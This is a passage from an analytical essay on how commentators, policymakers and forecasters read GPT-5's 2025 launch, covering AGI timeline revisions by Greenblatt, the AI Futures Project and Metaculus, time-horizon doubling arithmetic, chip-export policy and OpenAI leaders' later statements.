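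If this is right, new models will keep getting better at familiar kinds of problems but never become general, however high their scores. It would also explain why several companies had produced models of about the same ability. However, the Arizona State researchers trained small models on artificial puzzles, so their result is only indirect evidence about GPT-5. Marcus also cited GPT-5's poor result on ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzles. The test was a fair choice, but newer models now solve nearly all of its puzzles, which counts against his argument.

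OpenAI and other AI companies had begun sending engineers to work inside their customers' businesses. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, told Heikkilä and colleagues that companies wouldn't do this if they thought they were close to automating all human work. Mowshowitz replied that a company can sell products and pursue AGI at the same time, and that the sales help pay for the research. Kapoor's observation is evidence against the view that OpenAI privately expected AGI within months. It is much weaker evidence against an expectation of AGI within five years, because a company has to earn money over that period whether or not it expects AGI.

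### Three different conclusions

People drew at least three conclusions from GPT-5, often without separating them: that progress had stopped, that it was steady, and that AGI was decades away.

Hardly anyone who argued the matter at length believed that progress had stopped. That claim appeared mostly in headlines and summaries, such as the one above Wilkins's article *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, which described progress as "slowing down to a crawl". Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher writing for the University of Edinburgh, came closer to that view than most academics when he speculated that GPT-5's thinking model might only be existing models, queried repeatedly until they produced something better. Marcus, who has been associated with the phrase "hitting a wall" since 2022, uses it to mean "real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place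 on others". Newport forecast "steady but gradual advances", with dramatic change in programming and academia and the near-disappearance of a few occupations such as voice acting. A reader commenting on Newport's site objected that his title was misleading because it referred to AI, while his evidence concerned language models.

Mowshowitz, Lovely and Transformer also thought progress was steady, but they meant that the time horizon was doubling at regular intervals, whereas Newport meant a series of useful product updates. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, models can do tasks nearly eleven times as long after two years. Two people could therefore agree that GPT-5 was an ordinary, incremental release and still expect very different things from the next few releases.

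Even Marcus did not think AGI was decades away. He wrote in *OpenAI's Waterloo?* that it would come eventually, "maybe in the next decade", and told Newport that new techniques could bring it as early as the 2030s. On X he said he might agree with someone who expected it in eight to 15 years, though four still seemed very unlikely. In the New York Times he wrote only that the chances of AGI by 2027 "now seem remote". Few forecasters had a median that early, and many people on the other side of the argument could therefore have accepted that statement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the mood to the collapse of AI investment in the 1980s, as a warning about a financial bubble. He was also among the experts Lovely interviewed about why they were still worried about AI safety, for an MIT Technology Review article introduced in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

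### Views that GPT-5 confirmed

Many of the people who cited GPT-5 as a reason to doubt short timelines had doubted them for years. In an earlier post, *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus was already disappointed by GPT-4.5 and saw "almost zero chance" of AGI within two to three years. Most of the 475 researchers in a survey published in March 2025 already doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, told Heikkilä and colleagues that language models trained on text were bringing diminishing returns, but he saw no ceiling for the different approach he was promoting, which was based on video and other data.

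Steve Newman, a software engineer who considered many short timelines unrealistic, had drafted an essay on AGI shortly before GPT-5's launch. He reports in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* that the new model didn't lead him to change any of it. He only added a point about the router, which was that models that could solve PhD-level problems could not reliably tell which questions needed thought. The launch neither strengthened nor weakened his reasons for expecting a long wait, such as how slowly models learn from experience.

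A few public figures seemed to turn away from talk of AGI, though they may not have changed their forecasts. Fortune (2025) described a "vibe shift" and gave the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In April, Schmidt had predicted AGI within three to five years, and by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. He could have given that advice about what to build without changing his forecast. Fortune also cited Altman's remark that AGI was "not a super-useful term", but Altman had told Ben Thompson much the same in March.

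By October the argument had moved on from GPT-5. The blog Daily Planet collected remarks from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who agreed with some criticisms of language models, and from Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, who thought AGI was at least a decade away. The blog presented their remarks as vindicating Marcus, who had declared "Game over". Karpathy was criticising AI agents in general, which he thought were nowhere near good enough, rather than one disappointing release.

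### The reading in Washington

On 9 August, two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He said they had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. He called this a "Goldilocks" situation and wrote that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

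Sacks praised "strong improvement" across the leading companies and wrote that the situation could change. He did not name GPT-5 or claim that progress had stopped. He argued that the companies would not be so closely matched if one company's AI were already rapidly improving itself. That reasoning is sound, but hardly anyone had said this would be happening by August 2025. In *AI 2027*, the best-known story of this kind, AI takes over AI research during 2027, so similar scores in 2025 do not contradict it.

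On Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen endorsed Sacks's post even though he said he was quite pleased with GPT-5. He thought the model was evidence against the more extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". How strong a claim this is depends on what he meant by "imminent". GPT-5 made it unlikely that OpenAI would release AGI within months, but it did not rule out AGI in 2028 or 2030.

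Mowshowitz reported around the same time that Washington was "rapidly deciding" that GPT-5 was a failure and that AGI was no longer a worry. His evidence was mainly Sacks's post and an account by Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, who said people in Washington, many of whom barely used AI, kept asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. The report is second-hand and comes from people who wanted officials to take AGI more seriously, but it matches what Sacks and Krishnan were writing in public. Dean Ball, who had just left a White House post, disagreed with them and wrote that people who saw a slowdown in GPT-5 were "fooling themselves".

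### Policies and their dates

Commentators used GPT-5 to argue for opposite policies. Marcus wanted Congress to regulate AI companies for the harm they were already doing, including deepfakes, cybercrime and damage to mental health, and governments to fund research other than scaling. Newport called the slowdown a reprieve that gave time to write good regulation. Sacks saw it as a reason to welcome competition and avoid centralised control. Mowshowitz, who thought there was no slowdown, wanted the government to plan for AGI and keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

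Beliefs about timelines could matter most for chip exports. If AGI might arrive within a few years, computing power sold to a rival now could help decide who builds it. If AGI is far off, the case for selling chips and keeping foreign customers dependent on American technology is stronger. Heikkilä and colleagues reported that suspicions of a slowdown were "already starting to feed into" US policy. They and Lovely both noted that soon after Sacks's post, President Trump made a deal to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, whom the newspaper quoted, thought the administration's wish to spread American AI abroad was "likely due to" a changed belief about a sudden take-off.

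The dates don't support a link to GPT-5. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia announced in mid-July that the government had promised it licences for the H20, more than three weeks before the launch. The price, a 15% share of the sales for the government, came in August, and Transformer mentions reports that the White House's technology staff had not vetted the idea. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) notes that the administration had published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. The administration had dropped the previous government's safety-testing rules in January. Mowshowitz, who feared the effect of GPT-5 on Washington more than most, accepted that these officials had chosen their course months earlier and that the model was only their "latest talking point".

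Krishnan's defence of the policy in September did not rest on GPT-5 either. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) quotes him as saying of the race that "the metric is market share", meaning the share of the world that runs on American chips, models and applications. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued at the same event that selling chips to China would improve Chinese models and so defeat that purpose. Krishnan replied that the sales took revenue away from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reported that a day earlier he had stressed that the H20 was far weaker than the chips American companies could buy. He also cited the race with China as a reason not to let California set the rules for AI.

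McBride may still have been right that officials did not expect a sudden take-off, but they would have believed that before August. At most, GPT-5 made it easier to defend the policy and dismiss its critics. A model changed policy more clearly in 2026, in the other direction. After Anthropic's Mythos proved able to develop ways of breaking into computer systems, the White House opposed the company's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

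## How forecasters changed their timelines in the second half of 2025

By the end of 2025, several of the best-known AI forecasters expected AGI two to four years later than they had in the spring. By their own account, GPT-5 had little to do with the change. Some of it came before the launch, and much of the rest came from mistakes they found in their own calculations. The later forecasts therefore offer little support to the officials and commentators who decided in August that AGI was further off.

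### Ryan Greenblatt's update

The change most closely tied to the launch came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (20 August 2025), he lowered his probabilities for the full automation of AI research, meaning that AI can do all AI research and development without people. His estimate of the chance of this by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% in January to about 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell from about 50% to 45%.

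Greenblatt lowered his probability of AGI before 2029 by ten percentage points. He moved half of that to 2029 to 2032, which rose from 25% to 30%, and half to later dates or never, which rose from 50% to 55%. He had become much more doubtful about AGI within three years but only slightly more doubtful about AGI within eight.

At the start of the year, Greenblatt had seen good arguments that AI might soon improve very fast at programming. Reinforcement learning still used little computing power, so companies could quickly give it more, and OpenAI did not seem to have tried hard to train its models on long programming jobs. If those arguments had been right, he thought, the best models might have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. METR had measured 2.28 hours for GPT-5, 1.8 doublings short of that.

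He had given up much of this expectation before GPT-5 came out. In July he wrote that Anthropic's recent models had fallen somewhat short of it, that nobody seemed to have released a much better pretrained model, and that OpenAI had not substantially improved on o3 in the seven months since announcing it. He predicted a horizon of 2.75 hours for GPT-5 and said that one above six hours would indicate unusually fast progress. The measured horizon was about half an hour shorter than he predicted, which is roughly a quarter of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the pace he expected.

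A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have wanted a small, cheap model rather than the most impressive one it could build. Greenblatt replied in the comments at Redwood Research, "This update isn't mostly from GPT-5." He had used the launch to write up what he had learned during the year, and he conceded that "my timeline updates from 2025 as of GPT-5" might have been a more accurate title.

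GPT-5 still had some effect on forecasts. It was OpenAI's first major model since o3, so it was the best remaining chance for forecasts of fast progress to prove right. Greenblatt also thought OpenAI had probably not built it on a substantially better pretrained model, and took this as a sign that the company expected more from reinforcement learning than from pretraining.

### The arithmetic behind the new dates

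Greenblatt's dates come from counting doublings. To get from one time horizon to another takes

n = log2(target / start)

doublings, and n times the doubling time gives the wait. He estimated that horizons had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. But the speed-up in 2025 could have been a single jump when o3 came out, with ordinary progress since. For the next two years he expected doublings of about 170 days.

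Take first a 50% horizon of two working weeks, or 80 hours. From 2.28 hours,

log2(80 / 2.28) ≈ 5.1 doublings

and 5.1 doublings of 170 days take about 870 days. Counting from GPT-5's release, they end in the last days of December 2027, which agrees with Greenblatt's "around the start of 2028".

Greenblatt gave more weight to a harder milestone, 80% reliability on tasks that take a person a month. He thought AI research might start to speed up substantially at about that point, because AI would be doing much of it. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 25 minutes, and a working month is about 167 hours, so

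log2(167 × 60 / 25) ≈ 8.6 doublings

At 170 days each, they take four years and end in August 2029.

Reaching the same milestone by the start of 2028 would require a doubling about every 100 days over the 877 days after GPT-5's release. Greenblatt's figure was 96 days, which matches rounding up to nine doublings over the 864 days from the date of his post. Either way, progress would have to run at about twice its long-run pace for more than two years. He gave this a 25% chance and said he had thought it much more likely in January.

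Greenblatt thought it would probably take about two more years to get from month-long benchmark tasks to doing all of a research engineer's work, because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way of checking the result. He allowed roughly another three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. Counting from August 2029, these estimates put full automation between late 2031 and early 2033, in line with his 45% chance by the start of 2033. He could still imagine it happening before 2028, but mostly through a breakthrough large enough to break the trend.

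Greenblatt also saw a reasonable argument for raising his 2033 figure. Before 2025, one could suspect that progress would level off soon after GPT-4, but time horizons kept pace with the trend or beat it that year, which made a plateau less likely. He decided that this did not outweigh the absence of the unusually fast progress he had considered quite plausible.

His largest disagreements with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project concerned the two-year gap, which he thought Kokotajlo underestimated, and the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo gave more weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. A person who can manage a project lasting several months can usually manage one lasting years, so an AI that reached that level might need few new skills to go further. If the first doubling takes d days and each later one takes k times as long as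 the one before it, n doublings take

T = d × (1 − k^n) / (1 − k)

With d at 170 days and n at 8.6, a k of 0.9 brings the wait down from four years to about 2.8. A k of 1.1, which makes every doubling harder than the last, stretches it to about six. (These values of k are only examples.)

Greenblatt gave a 10% or 15% chance that such growth would halve the average doubling time before the one-month milestone, and he put Kokotajlo's estimate at about 35%. He argued that the measurements so far fitted a plain exponential well, and he expected AI to acquire the general skills needed for long projects later than people do. No result from GPT-5 could settle this, because the two curves hardly differ at 25 minutes.

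### Kokotajlo and Lifland

In August, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI to the end of 2029. He gave the new date the day after discussing timelines with Greenblatt, when he also recommended Greenblatt's post and said he agreed with its direction. AI Futures Project has published a dated history of his forecasts and those of his colleague Eli Lifland. AGI here means an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

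| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland first changed the forecast before GPT-5's release, attributing the change to corrections to the group's forecasting model and to "downlift", apparently meaning evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down. The second change followed early results from a new forecasting model. Kokotajlo said in November that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario from that spring. Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo named GPT-5 as the reason for a change.

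Newspapers made the shift look larger than it was. In January 2026 the Guardian, the Independent and others reported that an expert had postponed AI's possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project replied that these articles had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, and that some had attributed a forecast made with Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. Measured the same way both times, Kokotajlo's forecast was between two and three years later than in April 2025.

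### Whether GPT-5 fitted the AI 2027 curves

Within days of the launch, a commenter on a forecasting discussion argued that GPT-5 was strong evidence against the superexponential curve published with *AI 2027*. On that curve, the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, so it would have to grow almost tenfold in under five months, doubling about every 44 days. The scenario also had AI agents scoring 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but GPT-5 had scored about 75%.

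One of the forecast's authors agreed that progress was slower than in the scenario, and added that their own median had been later from the start. They apologised that the published curve was a simplified version of the group's forecasting model, and accepted that people could fairly judge them on it. But they said that in the full model, GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the central path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. The group had also found an error in how the model estimated AI's help with research. After the correction, the path fit past AI models much better but fit GPT-5 slightly worse.

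This defence is weaker than it sounds because the author chose simulations in which growth was superexponential and a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Such paths can stay low for a long time and then rise steeply, so one model in 2025 could hardly contradict them. The comparison shows that a 2027 arrival was still possible after GPT-5, but not how likely it was. The commenter also had a point about the 80% horizon, since the group later counted that horizon's slow growth as a reason for later dates.

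### The forecasting model of December 2025

At the end of December, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts from METR's trend and a guess at the time horizon an AI would need to do all of a company's coding. It then adjusts for three possibilities that a straight extrapolation leaves out: growth in computing power and staff may slow, AI may speed up its own development, and doubling the time horizon may get easier or harder as it lengthens. The forecasters run it many times with different settings to get a range of dates.

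The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's middle settings, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new one predicted December 2031. The group broke down the five-year difference between January 2027 and December 2031.

| Change | Approximate delay |
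|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a limit on progress | 1 year |

The largest item was a correction. If AI made researchers twice as productive, the old model assumed that software would improve twice as fast for ever. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In simplified form, the rate of progress is

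g = c × R × S^(−b)

where R is research effort, S is how efficient the software already is, c is a constant and b sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If b is zero, doubling R doubles the rate permanently. If b is 1, the extra speed has gone by the time S has doubled, because 2 × 2^(−1) = 1. The old model had in effect set b to zero without its authors noticing.

They had also overestimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In the old model, a system halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, provided half of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a superhuman coder made research nine times as fast, a system at the halfway point would already make it three times as fast. In the new model, the speed-up at that stage is much smaller. A programming error in the old model caused about half of the difference.

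AI Futures Project stated that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had, and its breakdown supports this. The group attributes only 0.6 of the five years to observed 80% horizons growing more slowly than its old settings predicted, and GPT-5 was just one of the AI systems behind that figure. Even if all the new estimates and the slower growth in resources count as evidence, changes to the model still account for three of the five years.

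The forecasters changed their dates less than the model's output changed, because they had never fully trusted the old version. In April, Lifland had given 2030 for a superhuman coder, while the model's median was late 2028. In December, Lifland gave mid-2032 for an Automated Coder, a closely related milestone at which AI can replace a company's whole coding staff. The new model's estimate with Lifland's settings was late 2030, but Lifland added time for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data. The forecast included a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before 2085.

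Kokotajlo felt that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He mostly went with the forecasting model anyway, and said this was why his timelines had lengthened. He also doubted that the fast growth in time horizons since 2024 would last. Companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low level, and he expected the growth to slow as reinforcement learning came to use most of their training compute.

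All these dates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the growth curve. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with a plain exponential and left his other settings alone, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved back five years, to 2034. A plain exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the group's model because changing only the setting for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The forecasts changed far less than that during 2025. The forecasters shortened their timelines again in April 2026, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) relies much more on new measurements to explain the change.

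### Metaculus around the launch

The forecasting site Metaculus publishes the median of more than a thousand people's forecasts and shows where it stood on particular dates. This record doesn't depend on individual forecasters' memories of why they changed their minds, which can be wrong. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) asks about strong AGI, and its *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a lower bar. Wiblin gives the figures for the start and end of the year.

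| Date | Strong AGI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | – |
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | – |
| 18 July 2025 | – | 2 May 2027 |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | – |
| 31 August 2025 | – | 19 April 2027 |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | 17 October 2027 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | – |

Over the year, the median forecast for strong AGI moved 28 months later. It first moved earlier amid the excitement over reasoning models, then moved 43 months later between February and the following January. It had already moved 27 of those 43 months by 9 August, two days after GPT-5's launch. Some forecasters may have reacted to GPT-5 within those two days, but that is unlikely to explain more than a small part of a change that had over five months to build up.

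Metaculus's lower-bar question is more useful for judging the effect of the launch, because it has figures from before and after. Its median moved 13 days earlier between 18 July and 31 August. If forecasters had taken GPT-5 as a sign that AI was stalling, a date less than two years away should have moved noticeably later. The median did not move later until September and October, when it moved by six months.

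By the end of October, Metaculus's median forecast for strong AGI was June 2033, 11 months later than it had been just after the launch. Part of that shift could be a delayed reaction to GPT-5, but forecasters had also had time to read Greenblatt's post and many other arguments for longer timelines. New forecasters may also account for some of the shift, since the number on the strong-AGI question grew from 1,499 in February to 1,741 by August.

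### Forecasts of 2025 itself

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right. The forecasts came from a survey taken around the start of 2025, which asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and worried about AI's risks, to predict several benchmark scores for the end of the year. Half of them expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030. If AI had improved less than people expected in 2025, that alone could have justified later dates.

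They were furthest off on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised total of about $16 billion when the real figure was about $30 billion, according to Wiblin. One participant, who scored their own answers for the blog Planned Obsolescence, had also been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

Technical progress in 2025 roughly matched the typical respondent's expectations, and commercial success far exceeded them. Greenblatt had some reason to lengthen his timelines because he had thought much faster progress was plausible. Others who revised their timelines must have changed their minds about something benchmark scores don't measure, such as how useful a high-scoring model would be.

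Anthropic largely kept its earlier forecast. In March 2025 it had told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September that this was still roughly the company's view, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, in which Greenblatt explains why he was sceptical.

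### Weak transfer and expensive training

Looking back in January 2026, Wiblin rejected the claim, popular among journalists and academics, that GPT-5 was a massive failure. He also thought the claim had little to do with why AI specialists lengthened their timelines. The first reason he gave for their change was that hope faded during 2025 that skills learned on checkable problems would carry over to messier work.

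A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that the limited transfer of skills between tasks had lengthened his timelines, because broad transfer could have made AI improve unexpectedly fast. If skills do not transfer, companies have to train for each kind of work separately, and the results of many kinds of work cannot be checked automatically. Wiblin expected transfer to remain limited even if the newest agents proved good at office work, since he thought Anthropic had trained them for it directly.

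The training also took a lot of computing power for what it taught. Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might teach a model as little as a millionth as much as pretraining per unit of computing power. Companies could make the first large increase because they started from almost nothing, but the world did not have enough chips for another thousandfold increase. Kokotajlo expected time horizons to grow more slowly for a similar reason, which would have applied even if GPT-5 had been well received.

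Wiblin also describes a growing gap between what models could do in demonstrations and how much they changed people's work, which made analysts trust their own impressions less. The old argument that programming is only part of AI research also gained force. If programming takes up half of a project's time, even AI that programs instantly would only halve the total time. A forecaster who had treated METR's software tasks as a stand-in for all research would have had to add time for the rest of the work.

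A delay of two or three years matters because progress could be much slower after the early 2030s. Wiblin argues that, if current growth continues, the AI industry will be using a very large share of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff by about 2032, and a single model might cost a trillion dollars to train. Companies could then no longer grow by taking resources from other industries. Forecasters who move their median into the early 2030s therefore have to allow for this slowdown, which helps to explain why some of their distributions have such long tails.

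### The cost of thinking time

The last of Wiblin's main technical reasons was the cost of inference scaling, which companies pay each time a model answers a question. He reported in January that some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer. He argued that nobody would pay ten times that for a slightly better result, so progress would have to slow until chips became cheaper.

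GPT-5 fit this argument poorly, because OpenAI had reported that it outperformed o3 with 50–80% fewer tokens. The price of a given level of performance was also falling quickly. In late 2024 OpenAI had spent about $4,500 per question to pass ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. A year later it matched that result for $11 per question.

In July, Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, partly withdrew the argument. Redwood Research had examined the costs of the AI systems in METR's tests and found that when they completed a task, they did so for around 3% of what a person would have cost. That share had stayed about the same as the tasks grew longer. The quantity to watch is

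cost ratio = (tokens × price per token) / (human hours × hourly wage)

The models were writing hundreds or thousands of times more text than a few years earlier, mainly because people had given them much bigger jobs. A job that takes a person ten times as long may also need ten times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per hour of human work stays the same. Models also wrote somewhat more than before on the same task, but lower token prices offset part of the added cost.

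At 3%, a company could give a model about 30 times as much thinking time before it cost as much as a person. This would be a one-time gain, and extra thinking helps less as it gets longer. Redwood's result also covers only one set of software tasks. Still, it removes much of the reason to think AI was about to become too expensive to improve. That argument was part of why forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025, and one of its most prominent advocates later found it much weaker than he had thought.

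### Continual learning and Karpathy's decade

GPT-5, like earlier models, lacked continual learning, and there was no visible progress on it in 2025. Forecasters who had always considered it essential therefore learned nothing from GPT-5. Wiblin includes the lack of continual learning among the older worries that people began to take more seriously in the second half of the year.

Forecasters disagreed about whether AI needs continual learning. Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's December post that continual learning and the ability to learn from few examples were the two most plausible limits on current methods. He thought human-level versions of both might be only a few years away, and that AI might automate most AI research without them. A company could instead retrain its models often, let them learn from the combined experience of every copy in use, and give them very large files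 of notes to work from. How strongly the lack of progress on continual learning in 2025 supports later dates depends on whether such substitutes work.

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work, as Wiblin recounts. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he reversed that judgement.

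## How OpenAI's leaders described progress after the launch

While several independent forecasters were moving their dates later, OpenAI's leaders mostly stopped giving dates for AGI. They instead described it as a period the world was already passing through, and set dates for research systems they hoped to build. Altman had used much of this language before the launch, though critics took it as a retreat after GPT-5. It is hard to show that the company's expectations had moved later.

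### August 2025

Soon after the launch, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term". He had just told reporters that GPT-5 was not AGI, so the remark could easily sound like an excuse. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, called the change of tone "especially striking" because talk of AGI had helped OpenAI raise billions of dollars.

On 14 August, a week after the launch, Altman and two other executives had dinner with ten reporters at a San Francisco restaurant. The conversation was on the record, which is rare for chief executives at such dinners, and Platformer, whose reporter attended, wrote that OpenAI was "clearly doing damage control". Altman admitted mistakes in the rollout. He said the company had assumed almost everyone would be happy with an upgrade and had not considered how attached some people were to GPT-4o. He did not apologise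 for the model's abilities, and said revenue from developers had roughly doubled in 48 hours.

Altman also said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5, but Roytburg quotes him as saying "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity". Nobody outside the company could check this. In October Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had not been "withholding something extremely crazy", so the unreleased models were probably better by an ordinary margin. The shortage of chips was serious enough that Altman told the reporters OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

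At the same dinner, he said that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI", and newspapers reported that he thought AI was a bubble. He added that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. The two opinions are compatible, since investors can overpay for a technology that keeps improving, and neither is a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

Altman was already talking about GPT-6. It would follow GPT-5 sooner than GPT-5 had followed GPT-4, and its main advance would be memory for a user's preferences, habits and tone of voice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6*. Futurism complained that he was promising huge things from the next model while GPT-5's rollout was still going wrong. But the promise was fairly modest, because remembering a user's preferences is not the continual learning that Altman had said at the launch briefing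 GPT-5 lacked.

Altman also told CNBC that AI would not get much better at chatting and might even get worse. The Decoder took him to mean that OpenAI was betting on agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. His claim fits the argument that a smarter model can't improve on the answers to many everyday questions. It also suited Altman to say this a week after many people had found GPT-5 disappointing.

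### The 2030 forecast and GPT-6

In late September an interviewer from the German news organisation Welt asked Altman when AI would be smarter than people in every respect. Altman would not name a year for superintelligence, but he said he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models doing things that people cannot do, according to a transcript on Dailymotion. He said he would also be surprised if progress in 2026 did not match that of 2024 and 2025.

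Fortune (2025) called Altman's 2030 prediction his boldest yet of when AI would surpass human intelligence, but slightly less optimistic than his rivals'. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to beat people at almost everything by 2027, and Elon Musk expected it to surpass the smartest human in 2026. But Altman had said he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030, and the comparison treats that date as his best guess. Someone who puts the chance of an event by 2030 at 90% may well have a median estimate of 2027 or 2028. The event he predicted was also vague, since computers have long done things that people cannot. He was a little more specific in saying that AI might plausibly make discoveries beyond unaided human scientists "in another couple of years", and that this would start to feel like superintelligence.

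Altman told Welt that GPT-5 was in many ways already smarter than he was, though it failed at many things that people find easy. In Berlin in February, he had said he did not expect to be smarter than GPT-5, and he evidently thought this forecast had come true. Yet only weeks before the Welt interview, he had told reporters that GPT-5 was not AGI. His Berlin audience may have understood the forecast as a prediction of AGI, but Altman evidently did not think a model was AGI just because it was smarter than he was.

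In October, Altman made a prediction about GPT-6 that was close to his most famous one about GPT-5. Tyler Cowen interviewed him at a conference on the 17th for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Altman said GPT-5 was the first model to show a "glimmer" of AI doing new science, by working out some small thing or helping with a paper. He saw "a chance" that GPT-6 would bring a leap in science like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in conversation. In March 2024 he had predicted a leap of that size for GPT-5, without calling it only a chance or limiting it to science. He ruled out releasing GPT-6 to scientific laboratories in 2025. When Cowen asked how long it would be before AI ran 85% of a sizeable division of OpenAI, Altman said a "small single-digit number of years".

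Altman also still used the term AGI. When Ben Thompson asked him that month what connected OpenAI's many recent deals, he said the company was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as if the terms were nearly interchangeable (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*).

### The research goals of 28 October

The clearest change came on 28 October, when Altman and Pachocki held a livestream about the company's plans, which OpenAI later posted on YouTube as *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). The main news was a new corporate structure, in which a non-profit foundation controls a commercial company, but Pachocki first revealed two internal research goals. OpenAI wanted to have "AI research interns" by September 2026 that could meaningfully speed up its own researchers, and an automated AI researcher by March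 2028 that could carry out larger research projects by itself. Pachocki added that superintelligence might be less than a decade away.

People sometimes misunderstood the purpose of these goals. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports Pachocki's warning that the automated AI researcher was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". The Decoder described the intern as a way to accelerate science in general, but Pachocki introduced it as an answer to how AI would affect OpenAI's own work. Most forecasts of very fast progress depend on AI helping to build better AI. The Information called an automated researcher the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

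Pachocki based his optimism partly on time horizons. He put current models at about five hours because they had matched the best contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. METR had measured a little over two hours for GPT-5. The two figures are compatible because competition problems are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, whereas METR's suite also includes messier engineering jobs. Nine days later, OpenAI wrote that models could do software tasks that take a person "more than an hour".

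METR's scale gives a rough idea of how ambitious the 2026 goal was. OpenAI later described the intern as a system for well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). If a few days means 24 working hours, then from GPT-5's 2.28 hours the goal needed

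log2(24 / 2.28) ≈ 3.4 doublings

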